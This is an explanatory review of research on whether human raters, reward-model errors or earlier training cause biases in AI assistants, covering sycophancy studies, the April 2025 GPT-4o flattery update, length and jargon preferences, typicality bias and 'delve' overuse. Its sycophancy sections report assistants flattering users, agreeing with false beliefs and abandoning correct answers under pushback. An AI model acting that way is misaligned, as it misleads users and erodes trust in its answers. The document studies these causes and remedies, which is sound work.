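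Differences between raters can affect a model only if the answers they compare differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o act as the rater and pick whichever answer was closer to a chosen value, such as traditional beliefs. They then trained two Llama models on its choices. When GPT-4o chose between PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the trained models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the untrained ones only about half the time, close to chance. The researchers then told one model to write four answers per prompt that represented diverse values. Models trained on choices between these answers did so 70% to 90% of the time.

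The artificial rater had the same strong preference in both cases, but the answers in the first set differed little on the trait it preferred. Ali and colleagues took their answers from a model without safety training, which they had sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. This probably gave the raters more to disagree about than ordinary training would, so the same differences between raters might have less effect there.

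### Opinions, mistakes and instructions

A skew in ratings may come from the raters' own opinions, from carelessness, or from faithfully following the developer's rules. People call all of these rater bias, but they have different remedies.

The studies of identity and belief set out to measure personal opinion, so Kirk and colleagues gave raters no guidelines, and Sap and colleagues avoided imposing a definition of toxicity. Commercial raters usually have rules to follow, which may suppress some of the differences between raters. The studies could therefore overstate how much the opinions of a company's raters affect its assistant, though they don't measure this.

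Carelessness is common enough that researchers screen for it. Ali and colleagues removed about 25% of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or giving suspiciously uniform answers. Random mistakes don't favour either answer, but they weaken the raters' influence. If careful raters would prefer one answer 80% of the time and a quarter of the labels are random, the recorded preference falls to 72.5% and the reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.97. The trained model then keeps more of the starting model's tendencies. Haste can also bias the ratings, for instance if hurried raters pick whichever answer looks more thorough, and collecting more labels doesn't remove that bias.

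The effect of instructions is easiest to see in InstructGPT, because OpenAI changed them partway through. It told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases during the final evaluations. A conscientious rater choosing between a very useful answer with a false claim and an accurate but less useful one might therefore prefer the first under the training instructions and the second under the evaluation instructions, without any change of opinion.

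The evaluation rules also covered cultural assumptions and politically sensitive facts. Under these rules, an answer shouldn't assume that "football" means American football or that "the president" means the president of the United States. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise rather than call the matter unclear. An American rater who would normally assume American football, or a rater who thinks Clinton belongs in jail, would have to set that view aside to follow the rules.

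If such rules produce a skew, recruiting a more representative panel won't remove it, because the new raters will follow the same rules. Altman's worry about how to select raters doesn't cover this case. The skew still counts as rater bias, but the employees who write the rules are responsible for it and can change them. A finished set of labels doesn't show whether a preference came from the rater or the instructions. To find out, a developer would have to change one while keeping the other fixed. Ouyang and colleagues say that the exact effect of instructions on labels and models needs more study.

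### Can raters agree and still be biased?

High agreement between raters can't rule out a bias that they all share, though it is often taken as a sign of good data. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a version of this for a model in which each rater adds a personal bonus to answers with some feature, such as length. Suppose three raters add bonuses of 1, 2 and 3 to long answers, which are in fact no better than short ones. They would vote the same way if their bonuses were 0, 1 and 2 and long answers were better by 1. Researchers can therefore use the votes to learn how the raters' biases differ from one another, but not how biased the raters are on average.

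Training can then amplify the biases that raters share. Ferrara and colleagues simulated 60 raters who, on average, favoured answers signed with certain kinds of first name. Ordinary DPO increased the model's use of the favoured kind from half the time to 96% of the time. Because the raters were simulated, this shows what training does to a shared bias, but not how common such biases are among people.

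Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could give a whole workforce a shared bias. Raters at the same vendor may work the same hours, face the same quotas and see the same upsetting material, and the strain could push their judgements in the same direction. They propose that people under prolonged stress prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. A stressed rater might favour an assistant that validates a grieving user's feelings at length over one that moves on to practical help.

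In their illustrative calculation, 20% of the labels come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the comforting answer. This raises the preference for that answer across all labels from 50% to 53%. By the formula for the best possible assistant, with β = 0.1, the assistant's share of comforting answers would then rise from 50% to about 77%.

Collecting more labels doesn't remove the shift, which can occur even if raters don't influence one another. If teammates' judgements are also correlated, the data contain less information than the same number of independent judgements would. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within each team, 1,000 raters in teams of 200 provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. This increases the margin of error on an even split from about 3 percentage points to about 14.

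A shift shared by all raters can make the labels look better. Suppose raters who normally split evenly between two answers get tired and start picking the shorter one 90% of the time. The chance that two raters agree rises from 50% to 82%, and a manager who checks only agreement would conclude that quality had improved.

The arithmetic is sound under its assumptions, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the rest as a hypothesis. The evidence that this kind of work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has shown that strain changed the preference labels behind any assistant. The size of the shift, the share of strained raters and the correlation within teams are illustrative values. None of the paper's five predictions has been tested yet. Testing the most direct one, that raters' preference for validating answers grows with their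 exposure to distressing content, requires records that only the companies have.

The authors also plan a pilot study of three public versions of the assistant Tülu 3, saved after successive stages of training. It would measure how quickly and strongly each version validates a distressed user, and whether that version does the same on neutral questions. The pilot is meant to check the measurements and can't identify a cause. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for Tülu 3's newly generated comparisons, so even a clear increase in validation after preference training wouldn't show that strained human raters caused it.

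## Did human raters teach assistants to flatter their users?

Sycophancy is the strongest case for the claim that raters are the main source of bias. A sycophantic assistant agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. People tend to like agreement and flattery, so raters who pick the more pleasing answer could teach an assistant to agree and flatter.

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested models with prompts in which a user gives a short biography and a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks a multiple-choice question about it. Larger models agreed with the user more often. But models without RLHF agreed about as often as models with it, so RLHF had neither created nor removed the tendency. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) ran the same kind of test on three newer base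 models, which agreed with the user about 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. This agreement may not be flattery, since a conservative's biography makes a conservative answer a more likely continuation of the text.

### Do raters prefer answers that agree with the user?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

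The researchers then looked for a cause in Anthropic's HH dataset. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

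At β = 0.1, a 56% preference for agreement, only six points above chance, would turn an even split between agreeing and correcting into about 92% agreement.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that corrected the user with answers that agreed convincingly. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, though this may only reflect higher scores for fuller answers. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably on harder misconceptions.

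The crowd workers' mistakes aren't good evidence of a taste for flattery. They weren't the user who held the misconception, so the agreeing answers didn't flatter them. They also couldn't look anything up, and the researchers had chosen each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. Some workers probably believed a well-written falsehood. Expert raters, or raters with time to check facts, might avoid these mistakes, but they could still like flattery.

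Training on the reward model's scores didn't always increase sycophancy either. One kind that Sharma and colleagues measured, repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, became less common when they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, but more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so they concluded that pretraining and SFT had probably contributed.

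### When does training amplify a preference for agreement?

Shapira and colleagues worked out the conditions under which raters' preferences make a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds "I think the answer is Yes". The correct answer is no. Sort the starting model's possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user, then pair each agreeing answer with each correcting one. The mixed-pair bias statistic, B, is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, with more weight on pairs that the starting model is more likely to produce:

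B = average of ln [P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred)]

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices correctly, B equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting answers. Only pairs with one answer of each kind show whether raters prefer agreement to correction. Comparing two agreeing answers only helps determine which of them scores higher, so a large preference dataset could contain very little information about sycophancy. When the Bradley-Terry model fits badly, B is less reliable, and in one constructed case B is positive even though agreeing answers get the lower average reward.

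To find the effect on behaviour, let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the KL penalty's weight. With β as the weight itself, their result is:

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

The covariance and the average are both over the starting model's answers. Because the denominator is always positive, agreement increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average exp(r/β) than correcting ones. If optimization is very weak, the condition is simply that agreeing answers have a higher average reward.

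Suppose the starting model agrees about muscle and fat 30% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of mixed pairs. Then B = ln(55/45), or about 0.20. At β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 7.4 for agreeing answers and 1 for correcting ones. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.4 − 1), or about 1.35, and the average factor is about 2.93. Dividing the covariance by the average factor gives a rise of 46 percentage points, from 30% to 76%.

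The average can also mislead. Suppose one in ten agreeing answers is crude and loses 99% of its comparisons, while the other nine are more persuasive and win 60% of theirs. Raters still prefer agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the crude answers pull B down to about −0.09. Extremely weak optimization would therefore reduce agreement very slightly. At β = 0.1, however, training almost eliminates the crude answers and strongly favours the persuasive ones, so agreement rises to about 96%. A developer who checked only the average rewards would expect agreement to fall.

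Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they told a model to write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

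Next, the researchers had a separate model write several answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. As the number of answers grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised fine-tuned version.

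The experiments support the link between reward and behaviour better than the link between raters and reward. The instructions to agree may have also made the responses warmer or more confident, and the reward models could have rewarded that style rather than the agreement itself. Part of the preference may also come from the underlying language models. The researchers didn't measure B in any group of raters.

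Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief in the prompt. The penalty is β times the logarithm of the average factor for agreeing answers divided by the average factor for correcting ones, or zero if the logarithm is negative. In the 55% example, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 7.4, or about 0.20, which returns agreement to 30%. They prove that this correction changes the ordinary RLHF result as little as possible while preventing any increase in sycophancy.

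The penalty wouldn't remove the 30% that was there before. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement and recognise false beliefs, and the researchers haven't trained a model with it. If it works, a developer could stop the amplification without replacing any raters.

### Was the habit there before the ratings?

If raters caused sycophancy, it should be rare in base models and appear once training on ratings begins. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is rare in base models in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They gave five base models, and the assistants built from them, multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". Other cues, such as irrelevant facts and wrongly answered examples, had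 less to do with pleasing the user. The researchers counted how often a model switched from the right answer to the wrong one suggested by the cue.

Four of the five base models switched 0.2% to 3.9% as many times as their assistants. For example, Llama's base model switched 11 times and its assistant about 5,950 times. These counts exaggerate the difference because the base models gave far fewer usable answers. Among cases where the model either kept the right answer or followed the cue, Llama's base model followed the cue 0.3% of the time and its assistant 47%. For OLMo 2, the figures were 8% and 65%.

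Qwen 2.5 was the exception. Its base model followed the cue in 54% of such cases and its assistant in only 24%. Qwen's developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter and balance the pretraining data, and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may explain the result, but they couldn't test it. If they are right, the people who rated an earlier Qwen assistant may have influenced the next base model, and comparing that model with its assistant would make their influence look like an effect of pretraining.

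Comparing a base model with its assistant also can't show that ratings caused a difference, because SFT could have caused it. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested OLMo 2 after each stage. The model switched 5.3% of its correct answers to the cue's answer before SFT and 57.7% after SFT, when it had been trained on demonstrations but not on preference data.

Yang and colleagues did a similar check on three other open models, using three measures of sycophancy:

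- **Pushback:** giving up a correct answer about maths or medicine when the user argues against it.
- **Opinion:** agreeing with the user's stated view, as in the test by Perez and colleagues.
- **Social:** giving advice that validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

| Measure | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
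| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
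| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference optimization increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The biggest increase after SFT was 11.7 points, on OLMo 3's opinion score. It came in the model's last training stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which used no preference data.

The base models gave in to pushback more than the finished assistants did, which seems to contradict the study by Gupta and colleagues. But the tests were very different. Gupta's team gave the model one cue and recorded a single-letter answer, while Yang's team used increasingly forceful rebuttals and let the model reply at length. A base model may resist a hint in an exam question but still have one side concede when it continues an argument.

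These results suggest that preference optimization didn't cause most of the sycophancy in these models, but human raters could still be responsible for it indirectly. Other companies' assistants wrote much of the SFT data, so the models could have learned sycophancy that human raters had taught those assistants.

Some of Tülu 3's preference ratings came from GPT-4o, so the preference stage didn't isolate the effect of human raters either. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy in each model, and in all three preference datasets the preferred answers matched it more strongly than the rejected ones. The preference data therefore leaned towards sycophancy, even though training on the data often didn't increase sycophancy.

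### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed assistant involved human feedback. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

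The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

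The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings behind the new signal came from users, not hired raters. If you count users as raters, this could still be rater bias, but a company can't screen and instruct hundreds of millions of users as it does contractors. It can decide how much weight their ratings get, and OpenAI had changed that weight. The company hasn't said how much of the main signal came from hired raters. If much of it did, the raters' judgements may have been restraining sycophancy.

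Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The episode shows that a developer can make an assistant much more sycophantic without changing its base model, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and didn't publish a comparison with and without that signal.

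### Would different raters have helped?

If people in general prefer agreement, replacing one group of raters with another won't remove sycophancy. This preference comes from the feedback, so it isn't model bias, but it isn't quite rater bias either, since different people would choose the same way.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for a preference for agreeable answers in three datasets. Crowd workers rated the answers in HH, users rated those in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and people from five countries rated those in Community Alignment. A language model scored how agreeable each answer was. When the two answers being compared had different scores, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in HH and Chatbot Arena but only 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

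The difference was larger when a user made a mistaken claim about morality or relationships. Raters in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was only 3.4 points in HH, and in Community Alignment raters favored the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. So people don't seem to universally prefer being told they're right, at least when they judge an assistant's answers. The datasets also had different prompts, answers and instructions, so the raters may not explain the whole difference.

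Shapira and colleagues predict that training will produce more sycophancy when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, because they may believe the mistakes in their own prompts. The Chatbot Arena result and the GPT-4o episode fit this prediction, but nobody has tested it directly. If it is correct, a developer could reduce sycophancy by having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers, without looking for people with different opinions.

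Even unbiased raters could teach sycophancy by accident. In HH and Chatbot Arena, raters favoured agreeable answers by about 14 points when the user's factual claim was correct, and agreement was therefore the right response. A model trained on many such comparisons might learn that raters prefer agreement, and agree with false claims too. Replacing the raters would not fix this, because new raters would make the same reasonable choices. The developer would need to add more prompts in which the user is wrong.

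AI feedback doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for 20 desirable qualities, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small Llama model with an AI judge that followed either one of these rules or a rule favouring the opposite quality. For all 20 qualities, models trained with the original rule wrongly agreed with users more often than those trained with the opposite rule, averaging 39.9% against 36.9%. This small difference came entirely from the judge's instructions.

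Instructions can also reduce sycophancy without changing the raters or their labels. Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. When they used the scores to pick the best of several answers, the chosen answers were less sycophantic than those picked without the request.

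## Did raters ask for long, formatted and similar answers?

Assistants write long answers, break them into lists, overuse words such as "delve", and often tell the same joke each time someone asks for one. Raters compared the answers, but they didn't necessarily like this style. With PPO, an assistant learns from a reward model's scores, and the reward model may have learned the raters' preferences badly. It can exaggerate a slight preference or reward something the raters disliked.

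Rater taste here means what people choose when two answers differ in only one feature. Reward-model error is the gap between that taste and the reward model's scores. Hiring new raters with the same taste wouldn't remove that error.

### Do people like what reward models reward?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A vague answer here is one that makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

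Ordinary preference data can't isolate the effect of a feature like length, because longer answers often contain more information too. So the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any accidental effects of rewriting would be similar in both. In one example of jargon, exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", while in the plain version it helps to maintain healthy blood pressure.

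The researchers made 100 such pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair. Most of the judges were crowd workers in the United States and Britain, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were technical. Four public reward models scored the same pairs.

People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. Across all five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

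The opposite signs are the best evidence against blaming the raters' own taste. Careless or divided judges could weaken a correlation, because random choices pull it towards zero, but that wouldn't explain why people on average slightly disliked what the reward models liked. The samples were small, but the margin of error on the human figure for length, about ten percentage points, isn't large enough to account for the difference.

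Lists were an exception. The reward models scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. If an assistant uses too many lists, raters' preferences may well be the reason. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found a much weaker human preference for formatted text (57%), but that figure comes from two people judging 30 pairs and is compatible with no preference.

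A reward model that favours the jargon version 47.5% of the time has almost no preference either way, so its error is failing to penalise jargon. Training with it might leave an assistant's use of jargon unchanged rather than increase it.

The people in this test didn't label the reward models' training data, and the raters who did could have had different tastes. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the collection used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair was a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

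The training data leaned slightly towards jargon, although people disliked jargon when it was the only difference. Perhaps the technical answers in Skywork were often more accurate too. The reward model is trained only on which answer won, so it can learn to reward jargon when the answer won because it was accurate. Length and vagueness had about the same relationship to the training labels as to people's choices in the test, so the original raters' tastes don't seem to explain why the reward models favoured length and vagueness.

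The researchers then tried to correct the reward models without collecting new human judgements. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a particular feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and kept the same winner. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, most or all of them made this way, which taught the models not to give an answer a high score just for having the feature.

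This method, counterfactual data augmentation, reduced the reward models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% of pairs to 32.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length and rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, but these changes could be due to chance. The method always lowers a reward model's scores for a feature, which is a mistake when people like the feature too. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The researchers didn't train assistants with the corrected reward models, so the effect on an assistant's style is unknown.

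### An older puzzle about length

Two years earlier, in *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a similar mismatch in WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to questions. Raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. Yet when a reward model trained on their choices scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length.

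PPO then increased the average answer length from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. About 98% of the gain in reward came from longer answers, and 2% from scoring better at a given length. The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting assistant to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO.

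The correlation of 0.72 doesn't prove that the reward model exaggerated the preference for length, because it measures how consistently the scores rose with length, not how steeply. A reward model that accurately learned a slight preference for length could also show a high correlation if it had learned little else. Even an accurate reward model could make answers much longer. At β = 0.1, a 55.7% preference for a long answer over a short one raises the long answer's probability from 50% to about 91%.

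A better test is to remove the preference from the data. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. Apparently the raters' slight preference for length was the easiest pattern to learn from their choices, and the reward model had learned little else. On another dataset, RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so the reward model still tended to give longer answers higher scores even when they won no more often in the data. No human had rated RLCD's answers; its makers generated the worse ones by methods such as asking a model to be unhelpful.

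*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) mentions that some benchmarks now adjust their scores for length. Researchers have also built length corrections into training objectives, and *BA-DPO* compares its own method with these. But the reward models in the 2025 study still favoured padded answers. The human figures of 55.7% and 33.7% don't show that people have turned against long answers, because the longer answers in WebGPT could be more informative, while GPT-4o was instructed to lengthen an answer and change nothing else.

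### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Repetitive answers may be a better case for blaming raters. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that is asked five times for a joke about coffee and answers each time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, they will favour conventional answers over unusual ones that are just as good. The researchers call this typicality bias.

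They measure how typical an answer is by its probability under a base model, and write the reward as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. (The researchers also include a noise term, which cancels out.) Putting this reward into the formula for the best possible assistant gives, for answers that are equally useful:

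π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β)

If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer. Preference collapse can exaggerate any majority preference, but typicality bias always pushes the assistant further towards what the starting model tended to write.

To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and calculated each answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, meaning that an answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had a 59% or 60% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

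In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one under the base model between 51.6% and 61.7% of the time, depending on the dataset and model. The researchers present this as a human tendency, but GPT-4 labelled one of the four datasets. They describe the labels in another, Skywork, as "hybrid", so the Skywork pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined may not reflect only human preferences either.

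The effect on an assistant is probably smaller than the formula implies. Suppose the starting model tells two equally good jokes, each 20 tokens long, in a ratio of 60 to 40. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the formula gives an exponent of 6.7 and raises the more common joke's share to 94%. But the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is 20 times as large for these jokes. Dividing α by 20 to correct for this gives an exponent of about 1.3 and a share of 63%. With the corrected α and β = 0.01, the share would be 83%, so typicality bias could still matter under very strong optimization.

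It's also unclear whether the preference for more typical answers is a bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and the better-written answer may also be more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* points out that when a model's text is sampled to be improbable, it is often defective. Some raters who chose the more typical answer may have chosen it because it was better.

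Other researchers trace repetition to training that doesn't depend on raters' taste. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that one version of the open model Olmo 3 lost most of its variety during SFT on answers from two other models, before it was trained on any preference data. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one more than 94% of the time, and links this to instruction training in general. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some tuned models instead give answers that are more varied than they should be.

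As a remedy, Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose asking the assistant for several answers together with their probabilities. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. Training therefore hadn't erased the alternatives, but they could have survived regardless of what caused the repetition. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique did about as well as asking for all the answers without probabilities, or slightly worse, so its success isn't strong support for the theory behind it.

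### Does "delve" come from the raters' English?

The word "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in biomedical abstracts in 2020 and 14.38 times per million in 2024. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words that had become much more common for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. A popular explanation is that AI companies hired raters in countries such as Nigeria, where words like "delve" are supposedly more common, and that these raters rewarded answers written in their own kind of English.

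Juzek and Ward checked the regional explanation against texts from different varieties of English and didn't find the 21 words especially common in any of them. The check was weak because most varieties had only about a million words of text. "Delve" appeared about 0.6 times per million words in the 2020 abstracts, so a sample that size might contain it once or not at all, and a moderate regional difference could go unnoticed. The explanation therefore lacks support, but the evidence doesn't rule it out.

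There is better evidence that the overuse begins after pretraining. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward had the base and assistant versions of a small Llama model continue nearly 10,000 abstracts from 2020. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the assistant 51.4 times. For "underscore", the rates were 4.3 and 124.9. Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible cause, because they know of no evidence that SFT leads to overused words. But the assistant had also gone through SFT, so the comparison can't rule out SFT as the cause.

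They also tested whether people like the overused words. They recruited 400 people from countries where English is widely used, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, to resemble the workforce companies often hire. Participants compared abstracts containing many of the words with abstracts of similar length containing few. After the researchers excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, the rest preferred the word-heavy version 52.4% of the time. At β = 0.1, even this slight preference would raise the word-heavy version's share from 50% to 72%.

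Participants didn't prefer the word-heavy abstract when it contained "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, and chose it only 46.6% of the time. In the earlier study, participants from India also disfavoured abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence. Participants may by then have learned to associate these words with AI, which the raters of the first assistants couldn't have done.

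Neither experiment can show that the taste is regional, because neither included a comparison group from, say, Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward suggest other reasons why raters might favour such words. Many raters are young, and most of the 21 words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT. Raters in a hurry may also treat scholarly vocabulary as a sign of quality. If so, paying raters to read more slowly might help more than hiring them from somewhere else.

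### How to trace a habit of style

An investigator can trace a habit of style with three checks:

- **Rater taste:** Show people pairs of answers that differ only in the habit, with the original raters' instructions and time limits. Do they prefer it?
- **Reward-model error:** Have the reward model score the same pairs. Does it favour the habit more than people do?
- **Earlier training:** Count how often the habit appears in the base model, after SFT and after preference optimization. Was it there before the preference data?

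More than one answer can be yes, because an assistant may learn a habit from demonstrations and a slight preference among raters may then strengthen it. The second check should compare both which version people and the reward model favour and how strongly, because optimization can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. With DPO, the investigator can instead use the reward implied by the change in each answer's probability.

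*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) shows why all three are necessary. It examines the overuse of sentences of the form "not X but Y" and names human feedback as probably the decisive cause. But it compares human writing only with the output of finished assistants, and acknowledges that this can't establish where the pattern came from. It also notes that the pattern is common in advertising copy and motivational posts, so a base model could have learned it from the web. If the pattern is already as frequent after SFT as in the finished assistant, preference training didn't add it. If it becomes frequent only during preference optimization, the paired answers can show whether people prefer it or only the reward model scores it higher.

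## What happens when the feedback stays the same and the base model changes?

Since a reward model normally starts as a copy of a language model, some of what it rewards may come from that model and not from the raters. Researchers can test this by starting from different language models and training each as a reward model on the same comparisons. Any systematic difference between the results must be model bias, because the raters, their instructions and their choices were all the same.

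### Freedom or love?

An early hint came from Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They studied ten public reward models, each built on a version of Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible reply, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama.

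One developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest to forms of "freedom". The lowest scores went mostly to violent words and slurs in the Gemma-based model, and mostly to fragments of computer code in the Llama-based one.

Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that the preference data caused this, because such words often appear in answers that raters reject as harmful. The same test may therefore have found one skew from the language model and another from the feedback.

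The researchers later estimated that, across all ten reward models, a shared base model explained about 27% of the variation in how closely two rankings agreed. But a model's rank on RewardBench, the general test of reward models, was a much better predictor, and the base model added little once the regression included both. The two factors are hard to separate in this sample because the three top-ranked models were all large Gemma models.

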